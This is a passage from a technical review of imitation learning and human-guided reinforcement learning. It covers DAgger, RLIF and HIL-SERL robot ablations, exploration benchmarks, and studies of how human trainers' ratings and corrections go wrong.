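with probability 1 − δ, where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If the only reward is one point for success, R is 1 and the horizon drops out altogether. With a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the learner within 0.1 of the expert, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon.

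The result holds if the candidate policies include the expert's own, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and all the steps share one set of parameters. The third condition explains why the earlier worst case still stands. If an agent needs a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with H because there are far more candidate policies, and the extra factor returns. DAgger can then help if the task is recoverable. When the parameters are shared, as they are in almost all practical imitation systems, no interactive method improves on cloning in every case.

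Human trainers can easily break the other two conditions. Someone who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right is an inconsistent expert. Foster and colleagues prove that with inconsistent experts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as H² when every step earns reward, unless single actions make little difference to the outcome. A person may also rely on something the agent can't perceive, so that no candidate policy matches the person's behavior. This can reduce the reward by up to RH times the per-step mismatch.

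Their experiments satisfy the conditions by design. The experts were trained networks, the researchers removed the randomness from the walking expert, and each learner had the same architecture as its expert. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the learner fell no further behind the expert as episodes got longer. On a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew with the length of the string, apparently because longer strings needed a more complicated expert.

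The comparison with DAgger also depends on how the trainer's effort is measured. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled situations instead of whole episodes. In their version of DAgger, the expert labels only one random moment from each attempt. This method has a better guarantee than cloning as long as each label takes much less than R/μ times the effort of one step of an ordinary demonstration, where R is the value of the whole task and μ is the value lost through one mistake. If a task is worth 1,000 points and a mistake loses ten, R/μ is 100, so a label can take many times the effort of a demonstration step and the guarantee is still better. In simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps, again with networks as experts, this method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

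Robot arms raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A policy that imitates an expert can press exactly the same button, but its joint speeds will nearly always be slightly off. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), simple policies that copy such actions can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that look harmless. For example, if a deviation of one millimetre grows by 5 per cent per step, it reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, so a little variety in how the trainer performs the task can be useful.

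### Tests in robotics

Two papers from August 2026 examined how much compounding matters in practice for action chunking, in which a robot predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before taking a new observation. Almost all large imitation-trained robot policies do this, and the usual explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation on a simulated robot that picks up a table leg, inserts it and screws it in. If compounding is the reason for chunking, reducing it should make it better to look again after every action. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, the robot did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding mattered. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best number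 of actions only slightly, and three rounds of HG-DAgger, each with 40 corrections, also had little effect on it.

Changing the expert had a much larger effect. The robot had only its last two camera frames to go on, and when the scripted expert also relied only on those, looking again after every action worked best. When the researchers gave the expert habits that depended on hidden memory, such as pausing for a fixed time or repeating an alignment a set number of times, longer chunks of actions worked better again. Human demonstrations produced the same pattern. A robot that can't remember how long it has paused or how many times it has lined up the leg may keep pausing or aligning without inserting it. The HG-DAgger corrections repaired missed insertions but didn't fix these loops, because the corrections contained the same habits.

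The compounding tests cover one simulated task with scripted experts, and they measure compounding indirectly, through the best chunk length, which can stay the same even when a robot's success rate improves. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. A robot that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an old observation, did as well as one that used chunks. They conclude that chunking reduces compounding mostly because the robot acts on earlier observations, and that making fewer decisions has a secondary effect, if any.

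A robot with a short memory can't properly use pauses in a demonstration as guidance, even though they aren't mistakes in the task. More demonstrations with the same pauses don't remove the ambiguity, but a longer memory can. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues' best robots with long memories succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, against 90.6 per cent for the best with two frames of memory. When a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, extending its memory from two frames to eight raised the best success rate from 75 to 90 per cent, though with only 20 trials per setting.

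### Surpassing a flawed trainer

All these guarantees compare the learner with its trainer. DAgger makes the learner a more faithful copy, but even a perfect copy of a poor driver drives poorly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a takeover as a signal that something went wrong, without assuming that the person's correction is good. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to act so that the person has no reason to step in. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, an agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while an agent trained on the penalty can learn to slow down earlier.

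The analysis separates two abilities. The trainer's skill is the reward the trainer would earn when in control. The trainer's judgement is the standard by which the trainer decides that the agent is doing badly, and it can be much better than the skill. Apart from an error term that both methods share, the guarantees are:

- for DAgger, a shortfall from the best possible policy no larger than that of the trainer's skill;
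- for RLIF, a shortfall no larger than that of the trainer's skill or judgement, whichever is better.

RLIF depends on takeovers being much more likely after bad actions than after good ones. It also assumes that the trainer's own way of doing the task would not provoke a takeover. In a simulated walking task, a trainer who scored about 20 per cent of the reference level produced an RLIF agent that scored 103 per cent and an HG-DAgger agent that scored 12 per cent. When takeovers came at random moments, the RLIF agent scored 19 per cent. The simulated trainer judged the agent with a separate value estimate, and worse estimates produced worse agents. An RLIF agent is therefore limited by the trainer's judgement rather than the trainer's skill. A real operator timed takeovers well enough for a robot arm to learn a tight peg insertion in 20 minutes, with a 100 per cent success rate.

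A reward from the task itself can remove that second limit too. The agent can then check the trainer's advice against what succeeds, and given enough exploration it can find the best policy even if the trainer's skill and judgement are both poor. Vecerik and colleagues' plug-inserting agents, for example, finished in fewer steps than the person who had trained them. This only works if the reward measures what people want and the agent can get enough practice.

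That practice may take many episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues compare the worst-case number of expert episodes needed for imitation with the number of practice episodes needed for reinforcement learning without a teacher. With 100 steps, two actions and a permitted shortfall of one point, reinforcement learning needs about 200 times as many episodes, ignoring constant factors. The two methods have different goals, though, because an imitation learner only has to match the expert, while a reinforcement learner has to find the best policy.

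In the lock, an agent can combine flawed advice with the final reward. It first tries the path that the trainer's 20 judgements imply, then every path that differs from it at one link, then every path that differs at two. This takes at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 attempts, instead of about a million. If each judgement has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the agent finds the right path 68 per cent of the time. If the trainer always misreads the same two links and no others, the agent always finds it.

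The search grows quickly with length, however. With 40 links the trainer makes four mistakes on average, and checking every path with up to four changes takes up to 102,091 attempts. At five seconds each, that is about six days, compared with 18 minutes for the shorter lock. If the mistakes are independent, the agent can first ask for five judgements per link, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of succeeding within 41 attempts. If the trainer consistently misreads four of the 40 links, asking again doesn't help, and the search can still take six days.

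## Trials with and without human guidance

To measure directly what guidance adds, researchers train the same agent on the same task with and without the trainer's help and compare the results, a procedure known as ablation. They can calculate how long an unguided agent needs to open the combination lock, but no such formula exists for a real task.

### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

The most informative ablation on real robots comes from HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects a robot arm with a 3D mouse. Luo and colleagues used it to teach one or two arms tasks such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard, mounting a car dashboard panel, threading a timing belt around pulleys and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower.

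The first step is to train a success classifier, a network that gives the agent a reward when the task looks finished and nothing otherwise. To collect training images, the operator steers the arm through the task and clicks the mouse button when the task is complete, which labels the camera images as successes or failures. Collecting the usual 200 successes and 1,000 failures takes about five minutes. The classifier typically labels more than 95 per cent of test images correctly, and the operator can add examples of the kinds it gets wrong.

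The operator next records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which fill the first of the two replay buffers. Then the robot starts practising. Ten times a second, the policy uses the camera images and readings such as the arm's position and speed to choose a movement. The operator takes over briefly if the arm gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from, sometimes several times in one attempt. Meanwhile, a second program keeps updating the reward estimates and the policy from both buffers, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot. The operator intervenes often at first, then less often and more briefly, until the robot succeeds alone.

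Human steps strongly influence training because half of every batch comes from the demonstration buffer. In the memory-card task, 20 demonstrations contain at most 2,000 steps, while the robot took 32,000 steps in training. Even with no interventions, the agent would by the end be sampling each demonstrated step at least 16 times as often as each of its own. The demonstrations also give the agent successes from which to estimate rewards for earlier steps, starting in the first minute of training.

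Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took six. Afterwards, each policy succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. (A policy that really fails 3 per cent of the time would still manage this about once in twenty tries.)

### Removing the trainer

Luo and colleagues repeated the training on three tasks with less guidance or none:

| Guidance | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
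|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or interventions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no interventions | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system, starting from 20 demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agents in the middle row had ten times as many demonstrations as the full system, so on the first two tasks the interventions provided a benefit that extra demonstrations did not. This fits the theory of copying errors, since interventions start from the robot's own mistakes. For flipping, demonstrations alone were enough, and the movement is so quick that an operator has little chance to help partway through. Luo and colleagues used no interventions for the Jenga task, and 30 demonstrations followed by 75 minutes of training still produced a policy that succeeded in every test.

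Even the agents in the top row had some human help. Their only reward came from a classifier trained on images that a person had labelled to define success, and their vision network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs.

The zeros come from only three tasks, and expert operators guided the successful runs. The starting positions also varied by only a few centimetres. In the *Science Robotics* version of their paper, Luo, Xu and colleagues describe these variations as small but argue that the tasks reflect realistic industrial tolerances. The longest jobs, such as assembling a whole shelf, used separately trained policies joined by scripted movements, so no single agent learned the full sequence. Luo and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the method extends to much longer tasks.

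The zero success rates also do not prove that an unguided robot would never learn. The full system took an hour and a half to learn the memory card task. A robot that practised alone for a month would have nearly 500 times as long, and there is no way to estimate from this experiment whether that would be enough.

### The same corrections, used differently

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the learning method matters when the human input stays the same. For ten tasks, they trained a second set of policies with HG-DAgger, which copies the operator's corrections and ignores the reward. Both sets had the same number of practice attempts and roughly the same number of interventions. For flipping and Jenga, where interventions were impractical, they instead compared against behaviour cloning from 200 and 50 demonstrations, respectively.

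The imitation policies succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average across all twelve tasks, and 54.2 per cent across the ten with matched human input. HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent on every task. The imitation policies came close to that when pressing a cable into a clip, at 95 per cent, but managed only 2 per cent on the timing belt. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

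Practising with a reward evtently made much better use of the operator's time than copying did. Luo and colleagues suggest that an agent practising for reward can correct its own errors, while a copying agent depends on corrections that may be inconsistent. More demonstrations wouldn't necessarily have helped the copying agent. In the flipping task, behaviour cloning succeeded 47 per cent of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46 per cent with 200. But both methods used a human trainer, so comparing them doesn't show what an unguided agent could do.

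### Stacking blocks

Demonstrations had already produced similar contrasts in simulation. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated arm to build towers of up to six blocks using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. Their unguided agent used hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the block's final position as if it had been the goal. This works well for pushing a block around a table, but stacking requires the arm to grip a block first, and random movements almost never do that.

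| Task | Practice only | Copying only | Demonstrations and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, reward for the finished tower | 0% | 65% | 99% |
| 3 blocks, reward for the finished tower | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 blocks, reward for each block placed | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Putting the demonstrations in the replay buffer, as Vecerik and colleagues did for the plug, was not enough to teach the agent to stack four blocks. The agent placed one block and then stopped, because reaching for the next might knock down what it had built. Nair and colleagues therefore added a term to the training that pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions, but only where the agent's estimates rate the demonstrator's action above its own. This filter also gives the agent some protection from a poor demonstrator. In a separate task, the agent learned to slide a puck to a target out of reach even though only seven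 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

With human guidance, success rates still fell as the task got longer. Each extra block adds 50 decisions, and the best success rate fell to 50 per cent for five blocks and 32 per cent for six, even when some practice attempts started partway through a demonstration. These figures are rough because they come from two training runs for five blocks and one for six.

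The unguided agent never learned to lift a single block to a point in the air, but this failure depended on how the task was set up. In the study that introduced hindsight replay, an agent learned the task without demonstrations when half of its attempts started with the block already in the gripper, which made it the easiest of that study's three tasks. Choosing that starting position also required human knowledge, but took only a moment.

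### Tasks that later agents learned alone

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, which the agent sees in first person. In each task, the agent must use objects correctly to reach a large apple, usually the only reward. In Baseball, for example, it has to find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal, use the ball to trigger a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to the apple. This can take hundreds of actions. The objects' shapes, colours and positions change every time, so an agent can't succeed by replaying recorded actions.

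Three experts recorded 100 demonstrations for each of eight tasks. An agent called R2D3 used these to learn six of the tasks, and it outscored the average demonstrator on four. The same agent without demonstrations never earned a positive reward on any task, despite training for at least 10 billion steps on each. Behaviour cloning from the same recordings failed on all eight.

The demonstrations helped partly by changing where the agent explored. In Push Blocks, where the agent must push a block of the right colour onto a sensor, R2D3 began to learn from the reward only after about 20 billion steps. But after five billion, it was already moving the blocks around, while the unguided agent was moving around the room at random. R2D3 did best when demonstrations made up a very small share of each training batch, far below the half that HIL-SERL uses. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that a larger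 share ties the agent too closely to the recorded cases.

In 2019 these tasks seemed too hard to learn without a trainer, especially as two other unguided agents had also failed. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reported strong performance on five of the eight with no demonstrations. Its agent predicts what it will observe next and earns a bonus where its predictions are poor, which draws it towards unfamiliar situations. It outscored humans on four tasks, including Throw Across, which is hard even for a skilful human player and which R2D3 had failed to learn from its 100 demonstrations. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) described an agent, rewarded for novelty, that beat human scores on six tasks, including Push Blocks.

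The unguided agent's zero scores on most of these tasks in 2019 therefore came from the way it explored. Not every curiosity bonus was enough to fix this, since agents using two older bonuses still got no positive score on most of the tasks in the *BYOL-Explore* tests.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was the standard example of a game that agents could not learn alone. The player moves an explorer through rooms of ladders, ropes and traps to collect keys and treasure. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard agents scored 2,500 points or less after as many as 22 billion frames, which is more than 11 years of continuous play at the game's normal speed.

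Salimans and Chen gave their agent one demonstration that scored 71,500 points, recorded with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent starts near the end of the recording and practises from there, rather than copying the moves. Once a fifth of its attempts score at least as well as the demonstrator did from that point, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the agent is playing from the beginning. In a toy task much like the combination lock, this reduced the search time from exponential in the number of links to quadratic. Working backwards can fail on tasks like Li's, but here the agent scored 74,500 after two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames.

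Go-Explore uses no human demonstration. The program keeps an archive of situations and counts two screens as the same situation if they match when shrunk to a coarse grey image. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that moment, tries up to 100 random actions and stores anything new. Restoring the game avoids a problem that ordinary agents have, which is that they often lose their way back to a promising place because the random variation they need for exploring also disrupts the return journey. Once the program has found high-scoring sequences of moves, it trains a policy on them with a modified form of Salimans and Chen's backward method, using these sequences in place of the human recording.

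Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) report in *First return, then explore* that the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The policies also exceeded average human scores on ten other games that had been hard for agents to explore or that agents had not yet played at human level.

These agents had no trainer, but they had other advantages. One was the ability to restore a saved moment, and researchers have debated whether that should be allowed. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that had to play its way back to each situation. It averaged 97,728, but its archive used features that the designers had picked out, such as the explorer's position and which keys it was holding. With both these features and the ability to restore saved moments, the average was 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Earlier agents with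 curiosity bonuses and neither advantage averaged about 11,500, which is still more than twice the average human score. An agent can therefore play Montezuma's Revenge reasonably well without a trainer or a restorable game.

Ecoffet and colleagues then tested Go-Explore on a task closer to the ones in HIL-SERL. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, in some cases behind a latched door. A standard agent found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did one with a curiosity bonus, even though it tracked the same features as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves with about a fiftieth as much practice, and its final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. It again restored saved moments, and the designers chose what it tracked, including whether the gripper was touching the object.

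### Go and StarCraft

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of an agent that did better without human examples. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of Go and let it play against itself, starting from random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against an earlier AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network only to predict expert players' moves. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

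AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, depended heavily on human data. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. It then practised against other versions of itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play and, at times, a reward for following human strategies. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. AlphaStar performed far worse when trained without the human data.

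Both agents learned from self-play, so self-play alone doesn't explain the difference. AlphaGo Zero could see the whole board and use the rules to search ahead before each move. AlphaStar saw only part of the map, had an enormous number of possible actions at each step and did not search ahead. An agent that begins with random actions in StarCraft is unlikely to find a sensible plan for building an army by chance, and it rarely needs one to win against an equally poor opponent. Human games are not always necessary for complex tasks, however. OpenAI's agents learned the video game Dota 2 through self-play without them, although designers had added rewards for intermediate achievements.

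### Why some agents can do without a trainer

The agents that succeeded alone had far more practice than a real robot can get. Gulcehre and colleagues' tasks each took at least ten billion steps, which would keep a single robot busy for about 32 years at HIL-SERL's rate of ten decisions a second. Go-Explore's search for the shelves used about 20 million frames, which would still take 23 days at that rate. A simulator can run many copies of a task at once, faster than real time, and failed attempts don't damage equipment.

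A simulator can also instantly return an agent to a useful saved state. The robot in the memory-card task can't jump back to the point where the card was almost in its slot, so someone has to bring it there, which is roughly what an operator's intervention does. Saved states and human corrections therefore serve partly the same purpose, which may be why agents in resettable simulators can often manage without corrections.

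Self-play solves a different part of the problem, because a game of Go always has a winner. Even two random players produce a win and a loss, so the agent has something to learn from after its first game. As it improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games close. A robot inserting a memory card has no opponent of its own standard, and its first thousand failures may all score zero. (Language models that practise on problems with checkable answers can also improve without worked solutions, but they start with a great deal of knowledge from human text and sometimes get the answer right from the outset.)

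A trainer can therefore help most when practice is slow, the agent can't easily return to promising situations, and early attempts get no reward. HIL-SERL's tasks meet all three conditions. But we can't tell from the trials how much each condition matters, because they differ in too many other ways, including their algorithms and computing power. Developers can sometimes change these conditions by training a robot in simulation first, if the simulation is accurate enough.

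### Faster, learnable or better

Measuring a speed-up requires a task that a guided and an unguided agent both eventually learn, as they did in the simpler tasks of Nair and colleagues. With demonstrations, their agent learned to push a block to a target about four times as fast as the unguided agent, and to slide a puck about twice as fast. These speed-ups are useful but far smaller than the million-to-one saving in the combination lock, presumably because random movements already nudge a block or puck often enough for the agent to learn from them.

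In the HIL-SERL, block-tower and R2D3 experiments, the unguided agents' learning curves stayed flat, which is evidence that guidance makes the tasks learnable. Each result holds only for the amount of practice and the exploration method tested. R2D3's evidence weakened once agents with better exploration methods learned most of its tasks without guidance. HIL-SERL's evidence is more useful in practice because a factory might also be limited to a few hours of training on a real robot. However, Luo and colleagues tested only one unguided agent, and a better one could still overturn the result.

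The evidence that guidance leads to a better final policy is much weaker. HIL-SERL's unguided agents never succeeded, so there is no successful unguided policy to compare with. In Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen's agent, trained from a single demonstration, scored far higher than unguided agents had by then. But its average score fell from 74,500 to about 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions. Go-Explore later averaged more than four times that lower score under similar conditions, partly because its policies had trained with such disruptions.

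In Go, an agent that started from human games lost every game to one trained without them. The best evidence that human data helps comes from StarCraft, where Vinyals and colleagues compared agents with and without human data inside the same system and found that the data made them much stronger. But the agents without it had limited training time, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

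## What mistakes human trainers make: studies with participants

The HIL-SERL robots had expert operators, and most earlier experiments with live ratings used fewer than ten trainers, often including the system's designers. To find out how well ordinary people do, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (*GUIDE*, 2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or algorithms and had them train agents in three simulated games.

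In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball, when to steer it and which way, and it earns points for the pins it knocks down. In Find Treasure, it has 15 seconds to reach a treasure in a maze and sees only the area it has already explored. Hide-and-Seek also takes place in a maze, but the target runs away. In both maze tasks, the agent earns ten points for success and loses one point per step.

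The trainer rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a window, and the software added each rating to the task's own reward. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the ratings. After about ten minutes the trainer stopped, and the network's predictions replaced the ratings for another ten.

Guidance made little difference on Bowling. On the two maze tasks, guided agents succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than the same learner without guidance, and beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 50 points. The unguided agents needed about twice as long to reach a given level, so guidance clearly sped up learning. It is less clear that guidance improved the final policy, because all runs ended after 20 minutes. In Find Treasure, guided agents were already covering the maze faster after two minutes of feedback, but later in training both kinds of agent explored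 at a similar rate. With more time, the unguided agents might have caught up in success rate too.

Before training, each participant took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time and spatial reasoning. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Scores on two puzzles about mentally turning shapes and fitting them together best predicted how good the agents would be, and people with fast reactions also did better in Hide-and-Seek. High scorers may have paid closer attention or played more video games, so these results don't show that spatial ability itself makes a better trainer. Most people didn't need unusual ability to be useful, though, since the guided agents, averaged over all 50 trainers, still did much better in the mazes than the unguided ones.

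### Standards that move

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the recordings of these 50 people. (They give the length of the Bowling feedback as five minutes, not ten.) They found that trainers often gave widely different ratings when the agent did nearly the same thing at moments far apart in a session. They suspect that people reward any kind of exploring at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal. A network trained to predict ratings from behaviour then has to fit contradictory ratings of nearly the same behaviour.

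Their solution is to compare only ratings from nearly the same moment. Suppose a rating is the quality q of the behaviour minus the trainer's current standard c. For two clips A and B a few seconds apart, the standard is about the same, so it cancels:

(q_A − c) − (q_B − c) = q_A − q_B.

The method takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it counts them as a tie. A reward model then learns from the comparisons in the usual way.

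Random noise could also explain different ratings of similar behaviour. Agents did worse when the comparisons could span the whole session, which is better evidence for drift because random noise would affect nearby and distant comparisons equally.

This method beat GUIDE on all three tasks when it used ratings from the 15 high scorers, but did slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure when it used ratings from all 50 people. A short window removes the effect of drifting standards but doesn't help if a trainer is careless.

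Ji and Chen therefore also combined the trainers. They trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on every pair of clips, with a close vote counting as a weak preference. On both maze tasks, the resulting agents beat agents trained with an expert-written reward for exploring and getting closer to the target. These runs lasted an hour, three times as long as GUIDE's. Voting worked about as well with all 50 people as with the best 15. In the mazes, it also worked better than training a single reward model on everyone's ratings, probably because different people's ratings of similar behaviour conflict. The drawback is that 50 people rating for ten minutes each adds up to more than eight hours of human time.

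An experiment with a virtual dog suggests one reason why standards change. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to teach the dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, but they had programmed all its behaviour in advance. In the first two attempts, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them and the good dog took the best route. In the third, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

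The first step of the detour was identical in all three groups, but people praised it when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. Its average rating was 9.8 for the dog that had been bad, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog.

COACH makes use of this pattern. It treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the action's total future reward, as before, and V(s) is what the agent earns on average from situation s with its current policy. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 5 and 8 points. For an agent that nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 3. Once the agent nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −3. COACH makes an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the rating.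 When a good action becomes a habit, its advantage shrinks to zero, and the trainer can stop praising it without undoing the lesson.

TAMER, by contrast, treats each rating as an example of what the action is worth. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for this, it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the robot's estimate of what staying still was worth.

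The dog experiment fits the advantage formula only roughly. The "alright" dog was repeating its usual route, so its first step had an advantage of zero, but people still rated that step well below zero. The evidence that COACH suits ordinary trainers is also thin, because the person who trained the robots was one of its designers. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount on later reward. They proved that, if the trainer is consistent, a corrected version converges whether the trainer rates actions by their immediate reward, by whether they are right or by their advantage.

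### The same clip, rated twice

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently people rate performance on a task that is easy to understand. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but nobody told the workers.

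On average, participants who rated clips as good or bad gave a clip the same rating both times 76.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Participants who rated clips with numbers repeated the exact number only 25.2 per cent of the time, but came within two points of it 77.7 per cent of the time.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often people make random mistakes. If every good/bad answer is wrong with probability e, two answers to the same clip agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 76.3 per cent then implies an error rate of about 14 per cent, which nearly doubles the number of answers an agent needs when two options are close. The true error rate may be higher, because making the same mistake twice counts as agreement. Some clips may have had no clearly right answer.

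The workers' standards also drifted. For 74 of the 90 people, the average rating changed noticeably between the first and second halves, and 48 of them became more generous. Some of these changes could be due to chance, but they were statistically significant for 15 of the 45 people who rated clips good or bad and for 27 of the 45 who gave numbers. The robot's behaviour was identical in both halves, so it can't explain these changes.

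People also use rating scales differently from one another. A typical person's ratings differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the others among people who gave numbers, and from those of 58 per cent among people who gave good/bad ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted clips of an agent's behaviour into rating classes, and some put only one clip into a class.

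A stable personal habit is fairly easy to correct. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY, which works out from each person's earlier ratings which numbers that person uses to mean "good" and which to mean "bad", and gives more weight to the clearer ratings. They trained a separate agent on each person's feedback. Agents that learned from the filtered numbers scored 4.2 points higher, on a scale from −50 to 14, than agents that learned from good/bad ratings, and 5.1 points higher than agents that learned from the unfiltered numbers. Giving numbers took people no longer than choosing between good and bad.

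### Late reactions and early praise

A correct rating can still mislead the agent if it is matched to the wrong action. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), a person controlled a robot and rated it at the same time. The person took about 660 milliseconds to respond to a change in the target position, and gave noticeably less feedback while correcting the movement. Zhang, Ji and colleagues allowed for longer delays. They matched each rating to what the agent had been doing two seconds earlier in Bowling and one second earlier in the mazes, because these shifts had worked best when they tried the tasks themselves.

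If ratings arrive late by a constant amount, the software credits them to later actions than the trainer meant, but it can correct this by shifting every rating back by that amount. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) points out that real delays vary with the trainer's concentration and the complexity of the scene. In its experiments, feedback could harm learning if the agent assumed that every rating was immediate. An algorithm that allowed for a range of delays learned even when the real delays followed a different pattern from the one it assumed.

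People also give praise too early. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Participants could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, yet 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. The learning algorithm could not recognise hints, so it credited the reward to what Sophie had already done. All but one participant still taught the task successfully.

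About 70 per cent of the participants' rewards were positive, and most people gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Several said they thought praise would work better. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

If a trainer rates every action too generously by the same amount, this does no harm to an agent that only compares actions with one another, as TAMER does. But an agent that adds up its ratings may keep collecting positive ratings instead of finishing the task. The robot arm, for example, got a higher total rating by stepping back and forth than by inserting the plug.

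### Taking over from a robot

Trainers who intervene must decide when to take over and what to do next. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions in *Q-OIL*. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm in 24 training runs across three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL's method. To judge the trainers' decisions, the researchers trained a separate reference agent for each task and used its estimates of the reward each situation and action would lead to.

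People usually took over after the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground, rather than in response to a single bad action. At the moment of takeover, the robot's action was about as good as its actions at other times. This is a problem for RLIF, which penalises the last action before a takeover. If a robot has been stuck for several seconds, that action may be no worse than the ones before it.

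The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's own in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. After a person's action during a takeover, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action. The ratio was 1.91 for full demonstrations, so people did worse when correcting a robot than when doing the whole task themselves. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person took over.

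These figures may make the corrections look worse than they were, because the reference agent had its own way of doing each task. For example, if it had learned to grip an object from the left, it might undervalue a sensible attempt to grip it from the right. The researchers found signs that people's corrections differed in this way from the strategies the robots finally learned. An agent that copies every correction can then mix two incompatible strategies.

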